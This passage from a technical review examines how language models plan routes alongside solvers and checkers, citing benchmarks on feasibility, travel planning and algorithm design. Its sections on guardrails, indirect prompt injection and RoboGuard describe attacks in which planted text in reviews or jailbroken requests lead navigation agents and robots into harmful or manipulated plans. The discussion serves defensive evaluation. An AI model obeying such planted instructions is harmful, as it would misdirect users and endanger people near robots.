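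The robot's shape also matters between waypoints. A long cart may fit in a corridor before and after a corner but hit the wall while turning. The checker in *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning* (2026) therefore fills in positions between the waypoints and tests the whole body at each one. If a vehicle has a limited turning radius, the checker must track its direction as well as its position. Otherwise it could accept a route on which the delivery van makes a U-turn in a street too narrow for it.

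A check made before departure cannot cover obstacles that move later. *Traversability-aware path planning in dynamic environments* (2025) reports that collisions occurred in simulation because the program that steers the robot around nearby obstacles reacted too slowly, even though the overall path was accurate.

*Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a valid route that failed on a real robot. Sun, Pong and Wang were preparing a robot with wheeled legs for a competition course with stairs and ledges. Under an early version of their software, the robot stalled at the first ledge in both full-speed runs, although it was following a path it had already completed under human control. The robot can climb a ledge only if it arrives within about 10 centimetres and 10 degrees of a workable approach, and the path did not include that requirement.

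The researchers added a check 0.7 metres before each ledge. If the robot is too far off, it turns or backs up and tries again. They then simulated disturbed approaches and counted how many crossings stayed within both limits:

| Method | Robot knows its exact position | Position estimate is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| Also slow down and track the path closely | 47.6% | 46.0% |
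| Also check the approach | 100% | 88.6% |

The last row shows a check that uses faulty data, which LLM-Advisor's noise test does not include. The limits and the code are the same in both columns, but about one crossing in nine ended outside the limits when the position estimate was noisy. The real robot completed all six competition runs with the check.

That experiment did not use a language model. *Robust Mobile Robot Path Planning via LLM-Based Dynamic Waypoint Generation* (2025) reports collisions and replanning while a robot followed a language model's waypoints, but the language models it used are long out of date.

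Some ground is physically passable but off limits, such as the area behind a row of traffic cones. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that only avoids obstacles. It stopped none of 30 unsafe runs in simulation and none of 15 on a real robot. The paper's own system, CORE, uses a vision-language model to identify areas to avoid from camera images, and a program to keep the robot out of them. CORE stopped 28 of the 30 runs and 13 of the 15. Its failures came from missing or wrong rules, or from rules applied to the wrong place, and none came from the program that enforces them.

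### When the checker is itself a language model

RouteLLM, which Zhe, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents*, ends with a "verifier agent". Other agents, all using GPT-4o, first interpret the request, choose the stops and set the preferences for a classical path search. The verifier agent combines their results into a complete route s and tests the limits that apply to the whole journey:

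g_j(s) ≤ θ_j for every such limit j.

Here g_j(s) might be the total travel time and θ_j the maximum the user allows.

If a program adds up the minutes and compares the totals, this test is sound for those limits. The paper doesn't specify whether a program or GPT-4o does the calculation. If GPT-4o does it, the sum may be wrong even though the formula is correct. The test also doesn't cover requirements on individual stops, such as a quiet café, which the other agents handle.

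Even a detected violation doesn't always stop the route. The verifier agent can ask for a new plan if the constraint is critical, but it can relax a soft one and add a note for the user. If D-A-B-C-D reaches C five minutes late, the driver may therefore get another route or the same route with a note, depending on how the system classified the deadline. That classification can go wrong. RouteLLM gives each preference a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means a hard constraint, and its F1 score for extracting preferences was 0.79. (F1 combines the share of preferences found with the share of answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

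Zhe and colleagues do not report how often the verifier agent accepted a bad route or rejected a good one. They measured how well the system interpreted 100 requests and showed how routes change with the user's preferences.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the error rates of language models that judge whether a household robot's task is safe. The test set has 300 harmful instructions, disguised by five known methods, and 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are language models trained to recognise unsafe content.

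| Judge, and what it reads | Attacks missed | Missed, with camera image | Harmless tasks blocked | Blocked, with camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, the instruction | 40% | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, the robot's plan | 44% | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| EMBGuard, the robot's plan | 38% | 66% | 31% | 19% |

The camera image made both judges more lenient towards harmful and harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household scene distracts from the danger in the text. A judge of delivery routes might do much better, since late arrivals are not disguised, but these results give little reason to trust one without testing it.

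### Instructions hidden in the data

A route planner may also read text written by third parties, such as hotel reviews and place descriptions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such text and the language model follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as one of authority, because the language model acts on the text as a command when it should treat it as information.

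*AgentSentry* (2026) gives the example of a user planning a five-day trip to Paris and London who wants the best-rated hotel in each city for at most $500 a day. The hotel reviews contain planted text. The planner makes the same searches as it would for an honest request, and only its final answer to the user changes. A checker that tests the chosen hotels and the budget before the language model writes this answer would find nothing wrong. This single example doesn't show how often such attacks work.

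How much harm planted text can do depends on what the language model controls. In LLM-Advisor, a manipulated proposal must still improve on the baseline route, as measured on the checker's map, which greatly limits what an attacker can do. In a loop whose checker tests only the deadline, the text could steer the van to D-C-A-B-D, which is on time but takes 15 minutes longer than necessary. There is less protection when the language model translates the request into a formal problem, because the text could make it omit the deadline, and the solver would then correctly solve the altered problem.

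Researchers have mostly measured attacks on simpler systems. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) added text to the input of two navigation agents that had no solver or checker. The attack succeeded in 75% of trials with the indoor agent and in all trials with the outdoor one. Reminding the indoor agent of its original goal reduced the attack's success rate only to 68.8%. The indoor agent ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its results may come from as few as 16 trials, because every indoor rate in the main comparison is a multiple of one sixteenth. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists other attacks on navigation with language models, including small changes of wording that caused errors mainly at intersections. No one seems to have published a test of planted text against a route planner that combines a language model with a solver or checker.

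### RoboGuard

One defence is to keep hostile text away from the component that writes the constraints. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses this defence and checks a robot's plan in two stages.

1. A separate language model reads the designer's safety rules, the list of actions the robot can take, and a map of regions and objects. It never reads the user's request. It turns the rules into formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not".
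2. A program translates the robot's plan into a sequence of actions and tests it against the formulas. If the plan violates them, the robot must follow a safe alternative.

The paper describes the second stage as keeping as much of the original plan as possible, but its printed algorithm either keeps the whole plan or discards it.

If the designer of the delivery van's system forbids bridges that are too weak for the van, and the map gives the old bridge's weight limit, the language model can write the formula "always not go to the old bridge". The program will then reject any plan that crosses the bridge, however the dispatcher words the request. If the map lists the bridge without a weight limit, the language model has no basis for writing the formula, and the program accepts a plan that crosses the bridge. This does not contradict the paper's theorem, which guarantees a safe plan for any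 proposal but counts a plan as safe if it satisfies the formulas.

In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard made an unprotected robot carry out 92.3% of harmful tasks. With RoboGuard, the figure fell to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could also read RoboGuard's map and formulas. On a real wheeled robot, the same type of attack always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it. Plain harmful requests failed even without RoboGuard. The robot completed every harmless task in both settings.

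Since the program always enforces the formulas, the remaining failures come from the language model that writes them. For example, it sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the model did not write out its reasoning, the success rate of attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The formulas also depend on what is on the map. When an attacker told the robot to collide with a person, RoboGuard at first let it explore because nobody was on the map yet. It wrote a formula to protect the person only after the robot had detected them.

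RoboGuard did less well in Wang and colleagues' household tests than in its original tests. When GPT-4o planned the tasks, RoboGuard reduced harmful outcomes from 47.7% to 23.9%, and harmless tasks took 2.8 times as long. One reason for the weaker results may be that the original tests mostly involved where a robot drives and what it looks for, whereas the household tasks include fires and poisoning.

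The benchmark also reports that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of attacks, but this can't be literally true, because blocking the other 18% could reduce harm by at most 18 percentage points, to about 30%. The 82% probably includes plans that RoboGuard rejected at first and accepted after revision.

In both sets of tests, the attackers changed only the user's request. They didn't plant text in the names or descriptions on the map, which RoboGuard's protected language model has to read.

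## Do the language models of 2026 still need a solver?

If a language model could reliably find good feasible routes by itself, it would need neither a solver nor a checker. Much of the evidence that models can't do this comes from older ones, so the answer may have changed. The answer also depends on whether the model has to write the route directly or can write and run a program that searches for one.

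### Routes without a solver or code

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) gave six language models 200 optimization problems from ten fields, including staff scheduling, bin packing and vehicle routing. Each prompt contained all the data, and the model had to answer in one turn without code, a solver or feedback. A program then checked every constraint and compared the result with the optimum from Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems, and 30.5% of its answers were both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum.

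Twenty of the problems were vehicle routing problems with time windows:

| Language model | Feasible answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16 |
| o4-mini | 15 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2 |

None of the 50 feasible answers was within 0.1% of the optimum, and only three were within 1%. The median answer was 9.85% longer than necessary. For comparison, D-B-C-A-D in the three-stop example takes 55 minutes, which is 10% longer than the best route's 50. The most common violation was visiting a customer outside the time window.

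The three OpenAI models found feasible solutions to 44 of 60 routing problems, and the three Anthropic and Google models to 6 of 60. The gap is much smaller across all ten fields, where, for example, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 50.5%. The Anthropic and Google models' low routing scores may be due more to something particular to these tasks, perhaps the required answer format, than to a general weakness at planning routes.

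The complete absence of optimal answers also calls for caution, because the models and the solver may have been given different problems. In facility location, none of the 102 feasible answers was optimal. The sample prompt for that field requires each car dealership to be supplied by exactly one centre, but the printed formulation lets the solver split a dealership's demand among several. If the test used that formulation, Gurobi's "optimum" could be cheaper than any answer that follows the prompt. The paper prints the mathematical formulation for that field only, so the routing problems could have a similar mismatch.

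Each language model also gave the wrong objective value for its own answer on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but a value 2.3 times too high. A system that accepts only lower-cost routes therefore has to calculate the cost itself, as LLM-Advisor's checker does.

Time windows are hard because an early choice can look sensible and still ruin the rest of the route, as when the van visits A first. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats constraints that depend on earlier actions as a separate category. It generates more than 30 types of problems, including routing and travel, each with a checklist of what a correct plan must satisfy. Even the strongest language models it tested solved only a limited share of the problems.

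Zhao and colleagues also used the checked problems to train a language model with reinforcement learning. This improved its results on TravelPlanner, which it had not seen in that training. A checker can thus be useful during training, although good training results don't guarantee that the model's next answer will be correct.

### Feasible trips that do not suit the traveller

*TREK* tests a newer language model, GPT-5.6, along with 14 others, but none from the Claude or Gemini families. The language model can search for flights, hotels, attractions and cars, and can use a tool that calculates travel times by the same rule as the grader. It gets at most 15 searches and submissions per trip. These are the results for three of the language models:

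| Share of tasks | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything booked exists | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Places are open and reachable in time | 86.3% | 44.8% | 14.1% |
| Stated and unstated needs are met | 50.7% | 32.8% | 30.2% |
| **Solvable trip passes every test** | **46.2%** | **17.1%** | **4.9%** |
| Impossible trip refused for the right reason | 97.0% | 93.6% | 91.0% |

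GPT-5.6 came first by a wide margin. The median model among the 15 tested solved 6.6% of the 533 solvable trips. GPT-5.6's 97% score for refusals covers only impossible requests, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly refused a possible trip.

Most of GPT-5.6's failures have little to do with searching for a route. Many requests describe the traveller, for example as elderly or as travelling with children, but don't list what such a person needs. The benchmark has a fixed list of facilities for each kind of traveller, and in each city at least one booking of each type must offer something from that list. GPT-5.6 failed this test on 53.7% of the requests that included such a description. About 85% of all tasks include one. If the same is true of the solvable tasks, roughly 240 of GPT-5.6's 287 failed trips failed this test, though some of them may have had other faults too.

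A trip can have real flights, open museums and enough time between them, and still be wrong for the person taking it. For example, an elderly traveller may need a hotel with a lift but not mention it in the request. If the language model also omits this constraint from the formal problem, the solver won't enforce it. If the model includes it, a solver can easily find a suitable hotel. It is harder for the model to infer that the constraint is needed, or to ask the traveller.

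A perfect solver would therefore raise GPT-5.6's score less than a better understanding of travellers would. A solver would still help, because about one in seven of the model's trips included a closed attraction or an impossible journey, even though it could have checked every travel time. DeepSeek-V3.2 would gain far more from a solver, because nearly everything it booked existed but it could rarely arrange those bookings into a feasible trip.

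### Letting the language model write the algorithm

The strongest case against a fixed solver comes from language models that write their own solvers. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol mathematical descriptions of problems in three areas of operations research, none of them routing: how much stock to order, which queue a server should work on next, and which products a shop should offer.

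Each request was a single prompt with no hints about good methods. The language model could run Python for up to an hour in total. It had SciPy, a scientific library that includes an integer-programming solver, but no specialised solver such as Gurobi. Baek used the language model in two ways. In one, it was given the numbers for a single problem and had to solve that problem. In the other, it was given only a description of a class of problems and had to write an algorithm for all of them. The algorithm was not allowed to call a language model.

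Baek compared the general algorithms with the best published result on each problem from the papers that introduced the problems, including exact optima where known. The algorithms came within 0.1% of that result, or beat it, on all but three of 3,440 problems. On six small stock problems with known optima, the algorithm written by GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, gave solutions that cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum. Solutions from the algorithm by GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight months later, cost at most 0.14% more.

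These problems differ from delivery planning in two ways. First, many of them have feasible answers that are easy to find. A shop may order any whole number of items up to a limit, so the algorithm only has to find a low-cost quantity, whereas half the possible stop sequences in the three-stop example make a delivery too late. Second, the prompt states the mathematics exactly, so the language model cannot omit a constraint while interpreting a request. The algorithms also come without proofs of quality, and they can perform poorly if the class of problems they are written for is badly chosen. When Baek asked for one algorithm for all queueing networks of a certain size, it did much worse than algorithms written for each type of network.

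*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Four coding agents (language models that can edit and run programs) had to improve an expert solver that keeps a population of tours and combines the good ones. The agents could practise on 33 problems. The researchers then ran the finished solvers on 21 larger problems with 21,000 to 48,000 cities, allowing an hour for each run. The table shows how much longer, on average, the tours were than the best known ones.

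| Solver | Practice problems | Larger test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| Original with a population of 100 instead of 300 | 0.022% | 0.014% |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 0.006% | 0.014% |
| Improved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.005% | 0.020% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 0.008% | 0.051% |
| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 0.073% |

All four agents greatly improved the original, but none did better on the test problems than a person could by changing one number. GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the four during practice and the worst in the test. Two of the largest problems caused most of its loss, and without them its average would be about 0.017%. All these differences are tiny for a delivery firm. On a 1,000-kilometre tour, 0.073% is 730 metres.

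Every tour was valid, but any order that visits each city once is a valid tour. When the agents had to write a solver from scratch, they fell far behind the expert solvers on this problem and on the carmaker Renault's truck-loading problem, which has delivery windows and rules about the order of loading. They beat the human-designed algorithms on a factory scheduling problem. The from-scratch tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra, so these results may understate what the best language models can do. None of the results from Tso and colleagues, *TREK*, Baek, or Lv and colleagues cover GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

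### Is it still a hybrid?

In September 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) asked ChatGPT to use OpenStreetMap, a free map of roads and paths, to plan running routes of 5 and 10 kilometres that started and ended at his house. His account, *Generating running routes with GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT Work*, reports that ChatGPT worked for 27 minutes and produced what he wanted, with a map and files for other devices. The shorter loop was 5.1 kilometres. When asked how it had made the routes, ChatGPT replied that it had looked up the address, downloaded the local roads and trails, and "calculated the loops locally".

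If that description is right, this was a hybrid in which the language model interpreted the request, fetched the data and wrote a program that computed the routes. It resembles the systems that translate a request into a formal problem, except that the language model also wrote the solver. The classical part has an even larger role in Baek's experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol designed the algorithm in place of a researcher, but the finished algorithm solves the problems without any language model.

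Other projects also keep an existing solver. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) has language models write programs that a solver can run. In *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a competition for AI agents that design algorithms, the starter code lets the agent's program use open-source solvers.

A newly written solver is less certain to be sound, which used to be the easiest condition to meet. Thousands of people have used and tested Z3, but perhaps only the language model has tested a program it just wrote. A separate feasibility checker can still reject an infeasible route, whatever mistakes the program contains, but it cannot confirm the program's claim that a route is the shortest or that no route exists.

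The checker also has to be independent, because a language model that misreads the request will repeat the mistake in its own tests. Lv and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the checker and ran the finished solvers separately on problems the agents had never seen. A delivery firm could do the same with its own checker and a set of past rounds. For very small rounds, it could also compare the program's answers with the best possible order. The tests should include some rounds as large as the real ones, since GPT-6 Astra's solver did well on the practice problems but lost most of its advantage on the largest test problems.

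Willison, or anyone else with the file and the map, could check the finished loop by measuring its length and seeing whether each section follows a road or path. He could not check the program, because ChatGPT did not show him the code. When he asked for it later, ChatGPT could no longer provide it, apparently because it had condensed the earlier conversation to save space.

Some of the most useful work in such a request is gathering information before the search starts. *ChatGPT Is Surprisingly Thorough at Planning Running Routes* (Voorhees, 2026) describes the same request for Voorhees's own town. ChatGPT also checked the town's website for roadworks and pavements, and the county's maps for paths separate from the roads. Its routes were within 100 metres of the requested lengths, and it noted where he should check that paths and crossings were safe. A fixed route planner using only OpenStreetMap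 would have missed any roadworks that weren't on the map. Both accounts are favourable, but neither author mentions having run the route, so they are better evidence about length than about safety.

### Cost and response time

Writing an algorithm once is much cheaper than asking a language model about every problem. Baek's timings for 19 stock-ordering problems make this clear:

| Use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Language model's time | Setup time per problem afterwards | Total for 19 problems | Average saving over the best published method |
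|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve each problem separately | 2,248 seconds per problem | 1.8 seconds | about 12 hours | 1.32% |
| Write one algorithm for all | 598 seconds, once | 3.0 seconds | about 11 minutes | 1.27% |

(The totals assume that the problems run one after another.)

The second method gives almost the same quality in about one sixty-fifth of the time, and the advantage grows with each further problem. A firm that plans rounds daily could spend ten minutes on a program once, then wait a few seconds for each plan. The program is then a fixed solver, with the same low running costs as one that a person wrote.

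A firm that asks a language model for routes directly pays for every answer. Tso and colleagues spent $0.50 to $3.00 per problem, depending on the model, so 100 rounds a day would cost $50 to $300 for routes that are often infeasible. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per trip in *TREK*. If this was the Sol version, each trip would cost between $0.18 and $0.92 at Willison's listed prices for September 2026, depending on how many of the tokens were output. Prices are falling quickly, and GPT-6 Sol already costs half as much per token.

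Waiting time may be harder to reduce. A runner can wait 27 minutes for a new loop, but a driver who finds a bridge closed cannot. If the program already exists, the driver's system only has to remove the bridge from the map and run the search again. Willison lost the code, so if he moves house, ChatGPT will have to write the program again, and it may write a different one.
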